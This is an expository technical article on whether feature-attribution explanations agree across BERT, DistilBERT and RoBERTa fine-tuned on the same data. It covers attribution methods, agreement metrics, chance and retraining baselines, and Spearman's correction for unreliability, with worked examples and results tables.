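# Do feature-attribution explanations agree across models fine-tuned on the same data? BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa

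## Feature attributions and the three models

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For a text classifier, the parts are words or fragments of words, which can be ranked by score. Developers use these rankings to debug a model or check it for bias. Analysts use them to learn about the subject matter, for instance which words distinguish an opinion column from a news report.

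For that last use, an analyst might train BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, to sort film reviews into positive and negative, then report the highest-scoring words as the ones that matter for film sentiment. Would RoBERTa or DistilBERT, two close relatives of BERT, have given the same list after training on the same reviews? The models' accuracy is little help in choosing between lists, because it is similar. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained all three on four datasets in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. On IMDB film reviews, BERT reached 92%, DistilBERT 93% and RoBERTa 95%. On a task of naming a person's profession from a short biography, all three scored 86%.

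In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) provide an early sign that the lists can differ. They trained three recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence word by word, on the same film-review sentences and listed the ten most important words for each network. Only "masterpiece", "dreadful" and "pathetic" appear on all three lists. "Disaster" scored 3.7 and 3.4 in the two better networks and 0.02 in the third. But the networks also differed in accuracy (52.6%, 50.1% and 45.3% on a five-way task), so the weakest may have learned less. The paper also gives only one list per design, so we can't tell how much a list would change if the same network were trained again.

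### Fine-tuning an encoder

BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa are transformer encoders, neural networks that turn text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that a classifier can use. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, each of which is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Each layer of the transformer then updates every token's vector by mixing in information from the other tokens, using attention weights that the network computes from the text.

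In pretraining, the encoder learns from a large body of unlabelled text, mainly by filling in hidden words. In fine-tuning, as described in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the developer adds one new output layer and trains the whole network on labelled examples of a single task. The new layer multiplies a summary vector of the text by a matrix with one row per label, and a softmax function turns the results into probabilities. With a summary vector of 768 numbers and two labels, that matrix holds 1,536 weights, while the encoder has 110 million, all of which fine-tuning adjusts. Nearly all of the classifier's weights therefore start at values learned in pretraining, which is one reason to suspect that the choice of encoder affects the explanations. Fine-tuning is also quick. Devlin and colleagues say that each of their results takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's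 machine-learning hardware, so researchers can fine-tune the same encoder many times and compare the results.

Some steps in fine-tuning are random. The new layer starts from random weights, the examples arrive in shuffled order, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. The seed, which is the starting value of the random number generator, fixes all these choices. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) point out that nothing distinguishes one seed from another in advance. Developers sometimes choose among seeds after training. When fine-tuning the larger version of BERT proved unstable on small datasets, Devlin and colleagues ran several restarts, with new shuffling and new starting weights, and kept the best model, so an explanation of that model describes only one of the several they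 trained.

### How the methods compute a score

Below, $f(x)$ is the model's score for the predicted class on text $x$, and $e_i$ is the input embedding of token $i$, the vector that represents the token.

The simplest method is gradient saliency:

$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_2$$

The gradient measures how sharply the model's score would change if the token's vector shifted slightly. It has one number per dimension of the embedding, and Zafar and colleagues reduce these to a single attribution score by taking the gradient's length. Length has no sign, so a word that pushes against the prediction can rank as high as one that supports it. Gradient × Input keeps the sign by multiplying the gradient by the embedding, $e_i \cdot \partial f/\partial e_i$. In their tests, it was usually much worse than gradient length at finding words whose removal changes the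 prediction.

Gradients have a known blind spot, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input on the flat part the gradient is zero, even though the input is the whole reason the output is 1. A classifier that is already certain can be flat in the same way. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

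$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Each input dimension receives a share of the change in score between the baseline and the text, and the shares add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line bring the sum within about 5% of this difference. A token's score is the sum of its dimensions' shares. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. No real sentence has such embeddings, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is a natural limit of unimportance.

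Integrated Gradients also satisfies implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions. This does not guarantee that attributions agree between fine-tuned encoders, because two encoders rarely give the same output for every text. Also, the "input" in the formula is the embedding, and BERT and RoBERTa have different embeddings for the same word.

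Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let $F$ be the set of words and $f(S)$ the model's score when only the words in $S$ are present. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the value of word $i$ as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big(f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big)$$

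In plain terms, as *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) puts it with an equivalent formula, this is the average effect of adding the word, taken over all the orders in which the words could arrive. A sentence of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so the exact sum is out of reach for most texts. KernelSHAP approximates it. It evaluates the model on a sample of subsets and fits a linear model to the scores, with weight

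$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

on each subset, where $M$ is the number of words. For 20 words, a subset containing a single word has weight 0.05 and a subset of ten has about one millionth. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the coefficients of the regression are the Shapley values.

LIME uses the same kind of regression with different weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, delete random sets of words from the text, record the model's output on each shortened version $z$, and choose the simple model $g$ that minimises

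$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is the distance between the shortened text and the original, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off, and $g$ may use only a fixed number of words. The coefficients describe how the model behaves on texts close to this one. Because LIME and KernelSHAP both sample, repeating either on an unchanged model can give slightly different scores.

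Leave-one-out deletes a single word and records the drop:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$$

A word's leave-one-out score is how much the model's output drops when only that word is removed. Li and colleagues built their lists this way, averaging the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label over all test sentences containing the word. Leave-one-out scores can differ from Shapley values. Suppose a review contains the words "superb" and "moving", and a model outputs 1 if either word is present and 0 otherwise. Deleting one word doesn't change the output, so leave-one-out gives both words a score of zero, although each has a Shapley value of one half.

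Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the output and passes the prediction score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the tokens. At each step a unit hands down what it received in proportion to what the units below contributed to it, and nothing may get lost on the way. Transformers make this awkward. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that Gradient × Input, which one can read as the most basic propagation rule, breaks the conservation requirement in two places. In the attention heads, the total can change because the mixing weights themselves depend on the tokens. In layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors, the total shrinks by the factor $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \mathrm{Var})$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $\mathrm{Var}$ the variance of the values, so almost nothing survives. Their fix treats the attention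 weights and the rescaling factor as constants while computing the explanation. For an attention head with inputs $x_i$, outputs $y_j$ and mixing weights $p_{ij}$, the rule becomes

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j)$$

Every token then gets relevance in proportion to its contribution to the output. The method does not satisfy implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that compute the same function, yet the method gives their inputs different relevance scores.

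Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace such differences to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare with, which path to integrate along, which perturbations count as nearby, and which quantity to conserve. They conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". A comparison between encoders therefore has to hold the method and its settings fixed, which is only partly possible with text. An all-zero embedding is a different reference point in BERT's vector space than in RoBERTa's, and methods often represent an absent token with a placeholder that the two encoders learned to treat differently.

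### Faithfulness

A list headed by "masterpiece" and "dreadful" looks right to anyone who has read film reviews, but that is no evidence that the model used those words. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies, so they call for grading how faithful explanations are instead of classing them as faithful or unfaithful.

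The usual test is erasure, which removes the top-ranked words and checks whether the prediction changes. Zafar and colleagues removed tokens in ranked order until the predicted label flipped. On IMDB reviews with KernelSHAP rankings, the label flipped after 10% of the tokens were removed for BERT, 11% for DistilBERT and 19% for RoBERTa. The corresponding figures were 46%, 52% and 53% with gradient saliency, and 58%, 63% and 58% with a random order. On this evidence, the choice of method matters considerably more than the choice of encoder, although KernelSHAP's figure for RoBERTa is nearly double that for BERT.

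These figures need some caution because a label may flip partly in reaction to the missing words, which make the text unlike anything in the training data. More troubling, when Zafar and colleagues reset the trained layers on top of BERT to random values, every method still beat a random order on film-review sentences, and KernelSHAP needed only about half as many deletions as the random order. A ranking can therefore pass an erasure test without reflecting anything the model learned about the task during fine-tuning.

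How to interpret a disagreement between two encoders also depends on what counts as a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature assumes, often without saying so, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it ranks words differently for two models with identical predictions. Without it, both rankings may be correct, because the models may reason differently.

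### BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa

The table compares the versions that most experiments use. Its figures come from Devlin and colleagues for BERT, from *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019), and from *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019).

| | BERT-base | DistilBERT | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Parameters | 110 million | 66 million | about 125 million |
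| Tokeniser | WordPiece, 30,000 tokens | same as BERT | byte-level byte-pair encoding, 50,000 tokens |
| Pretraining text | BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia (16 GB) | same as BERT | the same two plus news, web pages and stories (over 160 GB) |
| Pretraining objective | fill in hidden words; judge whether one passage follows another | fill in hidden words; match BERT's word probabilities and internal vectors | fill in hidden words |

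BERT and RoBERTa have almost the same architecture. Both have 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers, and RoBERTa's extra 15 million parameters come from its larger vocabulary. They differ in their pretraining. RoBERTa's pretraining used ten times as much text, made a new choice of hidden words each time a passage was repeated, and dropped the task of judging whether passages belong together. It also processed roughly sixteen times as many sequences, with 500,000 steps of about 8,000 sequences compared with BERT's million steps of 256.

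DistilBERT is a smaller copy of BERT. Sanh and colleagues built it from every second layer of BERT, then trained it to reproduce BERT's output. For a sentence such as "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful …", BERT gives high probability to "day" and "life" and a little to "future", "story" and "world". DistilBERT is trained to match that whole distribution, which requires the two models to share a vocabulary. Its performance depends more on what it takes from BERT than on what it learns directly from the text. Its score on a standard language benchmark fell by 3.69 points when it started from random weights instead of BERT's layers, by 2.96 when it wasn't trained to match BERT's probabilities, and by 0.31 when it wasn't trained to predict hidden words. The copying takes place during pretraining, and standard fine-tuning then uses only the task's labels. Whether DistilBERT also inherits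 BERT's explanations has to be tested.

A study of whether explanations from these three models agree "across architectures" mostly compares pretrained encoders, because no two of the models differ only in architecture. BERT and RoBERTa have nearly the same architecture but differ in pretraining and tokeniser. BERT and DistilBERT differ in depth, but they are not independent, since DistilBERT was distilled from BERT.

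The tokenisers complicate the comparison further. BERT and RoBERTa may split the same word at different points, so their token scores have to be merged into word scores before they can be compared. Bogaert and colleagues average the scores of a word's pieces. Summing them would be just as defensible, and would rank long words higher. The tokeniser can also affect the erasure test. Zafar and colleagues simulate a deletion by substituting the encoder's "unknown word" token, but RoBERTa's byte-level vocabulary can represent any text without one. The token probably appeared rarely or never in RoBERTa's pretraining, which could account for part of the model's higher deletion figures.

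### Two readings of a word ranking

On one reading, the ranking describes the task. The labels depend on information in certain words, any good model has to use those words, and explaining one model reveals them. Sundararajan and colleagues use attributions this way to look for rules that identify what kind of answer a question calls for. They found "how many", which people already used as a rule for numeric answers, and "total number", which was new. They also found "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, which is not a general fact about questions. Quirks of a dataset can produce similar results. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that distinguished posts on atheism from posts on Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Any model trained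 on these data could learn that pattern, so even a ranking that every encoder shares may describe the dataset more than the subject.

Some evidence makes it plausible that attributions agree because of the task. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) compared the scores of shared words across four datasets with similar content and found strong correlations for all four attribution methods. One of those methods did poorly in the paper's erasure tests, so a method can give consistent scores without being faithful. BERT was also the encoder each time, so the correlations could come from BERT as easily as from the tasks.

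On the other reading, the ranking describes only the model that produced it. Several words in a review may each be enough to determine its label, and which of them a network relies on may depend on its pretraining or seed. The analyst's list would then accurately describe that network but be a poor guide to film sentiment.

To decide between the readings, a study that applies one method to all three encoders must also compare explanations between models. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on film-review sentiment and computed SHAP values for each. Their measure compares the explanations of different reviews within a single model, so BERT and RoBERTa could both score well while relying on different words.

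A direct test gives two encoders the same texts and measures how closely their word rankings agree. This agreement should be compared with a retraining baseline, which is the agreement between two training runs of the same encoder that differ only in seed. If the ranking reflects the task, swapping BERT for RoBERTa should change it little more than changing the seed does, and both changes should be small. Cross-encoder agreement well below the baseline would mean that pretraining or the tokeniser affects the ranking. If the baseline itself is low, the ranking describes only the network from one training run, not BERT fine-tuned on these reviews in general. The answer may vary within a ranking, since the top few words could depend on the task while the order of the rest depends on the model.

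## How agreement between two explanations is measured

Suppose a developer fine-tunes BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on film reviews, and all three models label the sentence "The plot drags but the acting is superb" as positive. An attribution method then scores the eight words for each model. The rankings below are invented and order the words by the absolute value of their scores, since "drags" probably counts against a positive label and would otherwise rank last.

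| Rank | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb | superb | superb |
| 2 | drags | but | acting |
| 3 | but | drags | but |
| 4 | acting | acting | plot |
| 5 | plot | plot | drags |
| 6 to 8 | is, the, The | is, the, The | is, the, The |

### Rank correlation and overlap

Spearman correlation compares the whole rankings. With $n$ words and no ties, the form that *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) uses is

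$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $i$. BERT and DistilBERT differ only in that "drags" and "but" swap places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/504 = 0.976$. Between BERT and RoBERTa, "drags" moves three places, "acting" two and "plot" one. The sum is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, and $\rho = 1 - 84/504 = 0.833$.

Jaccard overlap uses only the top-ranked words in each explanation. It divides the number of words in both top sets by the number in at least one. Zafar and colleagues mostly use the top 25% of tokens, which here means two words. BERT's pair is "superb" and "drags", DistilBERT's is "superb" and "but", and RoBERTa's is "superb" and "acting". Any two of these pairs share one word out of three distinct words, so each overlap is 1/3.

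Spearman correlation places DistilBERT very close to BERT and RoBERTa noticeably further away, while top-two Jaccard places both equally far from BERT. Spearman uses the square of the number of places "drags" fell. Top-two Jaccard registers only that "drags" left the top two, so a fall of one place lowers it as much as a fall of three. The result changes again if the cutoff is moved to the top three words, where the Jaccard overlap with BERT is 1 for DistilBERT and 1/2 for RoBERTa.

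The three function words that come last in every ranking also raise the Spearman values considerably. Over the top five words alone, the correlation is only 0.30 between BERT and RoBERTa, and 0.90 between BERT and DistilBERT. In real texts, the lowest-ranked words more often reduce the correlation, because many unimportant words have nearly equal scores and tiny differences change their order. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrate this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Two methods both give "great" by far the highest score (1.00 and 0.80), but give the other six words scores between 0.01 and 0.06 in opposite orders. Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently, is −0.43. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) shows a similar effect with real models. In its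 heatmaps of one film-review sentence, almost all methods highlight "technically", yet the average τ between them is 0.01.

Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson correlation of the raw scores instead, which is 0.99 for their example. When they compared Integrated Gradients with a gradient-based version of SHAP on DistilBERT and IMDB reviews, the average agreement was 0.29 by Kendall and 0.55 by Pearson. But Pearson has the reverse weakness, because two models that agree on one dominant word and nothing else can have a correlation close to 1. In the example, removing "great" changes the correlation from 0.99 to −1.

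Rank-biased overlap is a compromise between comparing full rankings and comparing only the words above a cutoff. It models a reader who compares the top word of each list, then the top two, then the top three, and stops after each step with probability $1-p$. The measure is the expected share of words in common at the stopping point. In *Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?*, human annotators picked about three words per sentence, so Jørgensen, Caccavale and colleagues (2022) set $p$ to 0.68, which puts about 86% of the weight on the first three ranks. With that setting, the overlap in the example is 0.89 for BERT and DistilBERT and 0.82 for BERT and RoBERTa.

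Scores on one of these scales can't be converted into scores on another. *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (2012) makes this point about top-$k$ overlap and Kendall's τ, and it also holds for Jaccard and Spearman. Two equally long lists that share two thirds of their words have a Jaccard overlap of only 0.5, so the score can make agreement sound worse than it is. For an analyst who publishes a short list of words, top-word overlap is the more relevant measure, and reporting Spearman beside it shows whether the words that dropped out fell far in the ranking.

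### Agreement by chance

Two unrelated rankings have an expected Spearman correlation of zero, but their top sets still overlap. Suppose each ranking puts a word in its top set with probability $q$, independently of the other. The word is then in both sets with probability $q^2$ and in at least one with probability $2q - q^2$. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, proved that the expected overlap is the ratio of the two:

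$$E[J] = \frac{q^2}{2q-q^2} = \frac{q}{2-q}$$

At 25% this is 0.25/1.75, or 1/7 (about 0.14). At 10% it is 1/19 (about 0.05).

The formula comes from ecology, where the number of islands on which a species occurs is random. A top-25% set has a fixed size, which makes a difference in short texts. In an eight-word text, the set contains two words, and there are 28 possible pairs. One is identical to BERT's top pair (overlap 1), twelve share one word with it (overlap 1/3) and fifteen share none (overlap 0). The average over all 28 pairs is $(1 + 12/3)/28 = 5/28$, or about 0.18. As the text gets longer, the average falls towards 1/7.

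Since 13 of the 28 pairs reach 1/3 or more, an overlap of 1/3 on one short sentence is hardly evidence of agreement. Averages over many texts are much more informative, and Zafar and colleagues compute theirs from random samples of 1,000 test texts per dataset. One can also correct for chance text by text. Chung and colleagues subtract the expected overlap. Kuncheva's index, one of the most widely accepted measures according to *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024), rescales the number of common words $o$ so that chance gives zero and identical sets give one:

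$$KI = \frac{o\,n - k^2}{k(n-k)}$$

For $n = 8$, $k = 2$ and one common word, this also happens to equal 1/3.

Shuffling gives a floor for measures that have no convenient formula for one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open language models can explain closed ones, reports a floor of 0.175 from shuffled attributions and a ceiling of at least 0.913 from repeated sampling. The median agreement was 0.451, at most 37% of the way from floor to ceiling.

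### Lining up the words

Words split into several tokens complicate these measures even when both models use the same tokeniser. In an example from Zafar and colleagues, "deftly" is split into "def" and "tly", which take up two of the six places in a BERT model's top 25% and leave one fewer place for other words.

*ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses words as the common unit for 239 language models with many different tokenisers. It spreads each token's score evenly over the token's characters, then adds up the character scores in each word, using spaces to mark where words end. For example, if a tokeniser splits "superb" into "super", with a score of 0.30, and "b", with 0.10, each letter of "super" receives 0.06 and the "b" receives 0.10. The word then scores 5 × 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.40.

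Adding the two token scores directly would have given the same 0.40. Splitting scores across characters only changes the result when a token crosses a word boundary. RoBERTa's tokens often do, because they tend to include the space before a word. If the software counts that space as part of the token, one seventh of the score for " superb" goes to the space. Wang and colleagues assign spaces to the preceding word, so "is" would gain 0.057 that belongs to "superb". Trimming the leading space from each token first avoids this.

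Summing the scores of a word's pieces is one convention. Bogaert and colleagues average them, and *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses the highest. Suppose "superb" is split into two pieces that score 0.30 and 0.10, while "drags" and "but" are single tokens that score 0.35 and 0.25. "Superb" ranks first by sum (0.40), second by highest piece (0.30) and third by average (0.20).

Averaging subword scores can create disagreement between encoders where there is none. Suppose a second model's tokeniser keeps "superb" whole, with a score of 0.40, and all its other scores match the first model's. The two rankings are identical when subword scores are summed, but averaging lowers their Spearman correlation to 0.929 and their top-two overlap to 1/3, solely because the first model's tokeniser splits "superb".

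SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores add up to a change in the model's output, which is a good reason to sum the scores of a word's pieces. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) does so to preserve that total. Gradient saliency has no such total, so a careful study would report both summed and averaged scores. With SHAP, a study can also avoid combining pieces by computing values directly for larger units. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) describes doing this by dropping whole sentences from the input. Dropping whole words would give both encoders the same units.

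### Matching predictions and settings

An attribution score explains one output. If BERT calls a review positive and RoBERTa calls it negative, their rankings explain different outputs, so we would expect the rankings to differ. Zafar and colleagues therefore compare explanations only for texts on which both models predict the same label. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) applies a stricter filter. From 200 fine-tuned models, it keeps those whose accuracy does not differ significantly, and then keeps only the texts on which all the remaining models predict the same label.

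The filter probably keeps the clearer texts, so the results may not hold for borderline reviews, and it discards more texts as a study includes more models. It isn't clear whether this raises or lowers the measured agreement. Jukić and colleagues found that different methods applied to the same model agreed less on examples that were easy to learn, although one might expect the opposite. Two models that predict the same label can also differ in confidence, with one giving "positive" a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.99.

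The attribution method and its settings have to stay fixed too. Zafar and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients with 50 steps from an "unknown word" embedding baseline, and KernelSHAP with $2L + 2{,}048$ subsets for a text of $L$ tokens. If a study used that baseline for BERT and an all-zero baseline for RoBERTa, a difference could come from either the encoder or the baseline. The definition of an absent word also matters. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing the missing words with reference values and averaging the model's output over inputs that contain the remaining words. These give the same Shapley values only when the words occur independently of one another, which is never true of ordinary sentences.

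For methods that sample, such as KernelSHAP, *More Than Words* also proposes running the method several times on the same model and text and taking the median Jaccard overlap between the runs. If that overlap is low, the disagreement between two models may come largely from sampling, and more samples would reduce it. Gradient saliency and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid this problem because they are deterministic once the model and settings are fixed.

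### The retraining baseline

Suppose explanations from BERT and RoBERTa have an average correlation of 0.45 after these precautions. Whether that is low depends on the retraining baseline, so a study needs several training runs of each encoder.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies this design to tabular data. It compares XGBoost, a decision-tree method, with a linear model on identical data splits, and uses pairs of XGBoost models with different seeds as the baseline. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports a similar baseline for the predictions of image models. It trains each architecture ten times and averages the correlation over all 45 pairs of runs. Ten runs each of BERT and RoBERTa would give 45 pairs within each encoder and 100 between them. These pairs are not independent, because each model appears in many of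 them, so the margin of error should come from resampling whole models. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) also uses ten seeds per model, and measures differences between seeds, models and attribution methods separately.

The baseline level depends on what changes between runs. In the test by Zafar and colleagues, only the starting weights of the new layers differ. In the 200-model experiments, the seed also controls the order of the training data and dropout. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compares ten BERT models pretrained from different random weights. This last baseline is the most demanding for a claim about BERT and RoBERTa. If two separately pretrained BERTs disagree as much as BERT and RoBERTa do, the disagreement isn't evidence that RoBERTa's larger corpus or different tokeniser had any effect.

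Researchers disagree about how to interpret a low baseline. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) assumes that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint use comparable features, at least when they are all highly accurate, and so counts disagreement between seeds against the attribution method. This assumption is hard to verify, since models can make the same predictions for different reasons. The comparison between encoders doesn't depend on settling this, because the variation between seeds occurs without any change of encoder, whether it comes from the method or the models.

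### Correcting for unreliability

The baseline also limits how high cross-encoder agreement can go. Write the score that one BERT run gives a word as $X = T_A + E_A$, where $T_A$ is the word's average score over all possible seeds and $E_A$ is the part specific to this run. Two BERT runs have only $T_A$ in common, so their correlation is $r_{AA} = \mathrm{Var}(T_A)/\mathrm{Var}(X)$, which statisticians call the reliability. Define $T_B$ and $r_{BB}$ for RoBERTa in the same way. If the run-specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between a BERT run and a RoBERTa run is

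$$r_{AB} = r_T\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_T = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}$$

where $r_T$ is the correlation between $T_A$ and $T_B$. The psychologist Charles Spearman published this correction in 1904.

As a made-up example, if attributions from two BERT runs correlate at 0.81, those from two RoBERTa runs at 0.64, and those from BERT and RoBERTa at 0.45, the ceiling on the correlation between the two encoders is $\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.64} = 0.72$. The corrected agreement is then $0.45/0.72 = 0.625$. Variation between runs accounts for some of the apparent gap between the encoders, but a corrected value well below 1 suggests that a real difference remains.

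An example from biology shows how much the correction can matter and how much it depends on the choice of baseline. *Accounting for Experimental Noise* (Csárdi, Franks and colleagues, 2015) examined why messenger RNA and protein levels in yeast had a median correlation of only 0.54. Different studies of the same quantity correlated at 0.62 for RNA and 0.57 for protein, so a perfect relationship would have produced a measured correlation of about 0.60. Dividing 0.54 by that ceiling gives about 0.9. Repeats within a single study correlated at 0.97 and 0.93, and using those figures as the reliabilities would have given a corrected value of only 0.57. Csárdi and colleagues considered the within-study figures too high because repeats in one laboratory share its biases. Fine-tuning runs that all start from one pretrained BERT similarly share that model's biases.

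The correction depends on three assumptions, which *Measured or Real?* (2026) sets out for measurements taken from neural networks. The noise must average to zero for every item, the errors in the two measurements must be independent, and no run may shift all the items together. Independence is easy to break by accident. In one of the paper's experiments, the errors of two scores from the same training run were correlated at 0.28. BERT and RoBERTa runs with the same seed may see the training examples in the same order, which could correlate their errors, so computing $r_{AB}$ from runs with different seeds is safer. The effect may be small. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which compares the internal representations of two language models, using the same sample of sentences for both raised their agreement by 0.035.

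Low reliability makes the corrected value unstable. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) simulated psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80 and realistic noise. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about a tenth were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The reliabilities are also estimates, and Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, gives a standard error that accounts for this. If each of the three figures in the BERT and RoBERTa example had an independent standard error of 0.05, the 95% interval around 0.625 would run from about 0.48 to 0.77. For these reasons, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* always reports the raw value next to the corrected one.

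The derivation applies to correlations between scores. With Spearman correlations, it describes the relation between average ranks. It doesn't apply to Jaccard overlap, which is not a correlation. For Jaccard overlap, the simplest approach is to compare the cross-encoder overlap with the two retraining baselines and the chance level.

The raw figure of 0.45 is the correlation to expect between the explanations of one BERT and one RoBERTa. The corrected figure of 0.625 applies to explanations averaged over a very large number of runs of each encoder, and averaging over ten runs of each would already give about 0.60. But such an average may not describe any actual model. If half of the BERT runs relied on "superb" and the other half on "drags", both words would rank high in the average, although no single run used both.

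## The same encoder fine-tuned twice

Zafar and colleagues measured the retraining baseline for BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and DistilRoBERTa, a six-layer model distilled from RoBERTa. They put the same small classifier on top of each encoder. It averages the token vectors, passes the average through a 512-unit layer and outputs a score for each label. They trained every model twice on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random starting weights of the new layers.

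The experiments used four datasets: about 4,800 financial news headlines (the Financial Phrase Bank), 9,600 sentences from film reviews (SST-2), 50,000 full reviews (IMDB) and 398,000 short biographies (Bios). On each dataset, the encoders were about equally accurate, with scores of 82% to 85% on the headlines and 87% to 91% on SST-2. Two runs of the same encoder gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the texts.

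The explanations varied more. Both runs give a positive label to an SST-2 sentence that calls a film "a deftly wrought suspense yarn". With gradient saliency, the top quarter of tokens for the first run is "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie". For the second run it is "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and the two halves of "deftly". The runs share two of the ten distinct tokens, an overlap of 20%. On another positive sentence, about "an infectious cultural fable", they have the same top five tokens.

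### Differences between the encoders

The table shows the average Jaccard overlap, in percent, between the top 25% of tokens in the two runs. SmoothGrad is a variant of gradient saliency that averages the gradient over several copies of the text (ten here), each with random noise added to its embeddings.

| Dataset | Method | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
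| Headlines | Gradient saliency | 65 | 77 | 52 | 67 |
| | SmoothGrad | 53 | 70 | 66 | 62 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 46 | 68 | 35 | 51 |
| | KernelSHAP | 57 | 64 | 55 | 55 |
| SST-2 | Gradient saliency | 63 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| | SmoothGrad | 68 | 70 | 63 | 66 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 53 | 71 | 37 | 50 |
| | KernelSHAP | 63 | 66 | 65 | 62 |
| IMDB | Gradient saliency | 72 | 78 | 47 | 72 |
| | SmoothGrad | 57 | 76 | 45 | 75 |
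| | Integrated Gradients | 65 | 82 | 36 | 68 |
| | KernelSHAP | 68 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Bios | Gradient saliency | 76 | 81 | 70 | 75 |
| | SmoothGrad | 75 | 81 | 70 | 78 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 49 | 73 | 51 | 68 |
| | KernelSHAP | 72 | 75 | 71 | 69 |

DistilBERT has the highest overlap in all 16 rows. RoBERTa has the lowest in 11 and ties for lowest in one more. The gap is widest for Integrated Gradients on IMDB, where the overlap is 82 for DistilBERT, 65 for BERT and 36 for RoBERTa. In a review of 200 tokens, each top quarter holds 50, and these overlaps correspond to about 45, 39 and 26 shared tokens. Two random sets of 50 would share about 12.

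An encoder's accuracy does not indicate how repeatable its explanations are. RoBERTa was the most accurate on three datasets and tied with the others on Bios. Its two runs also agreed on labels about as often as the other encoders' runs did, or more often.

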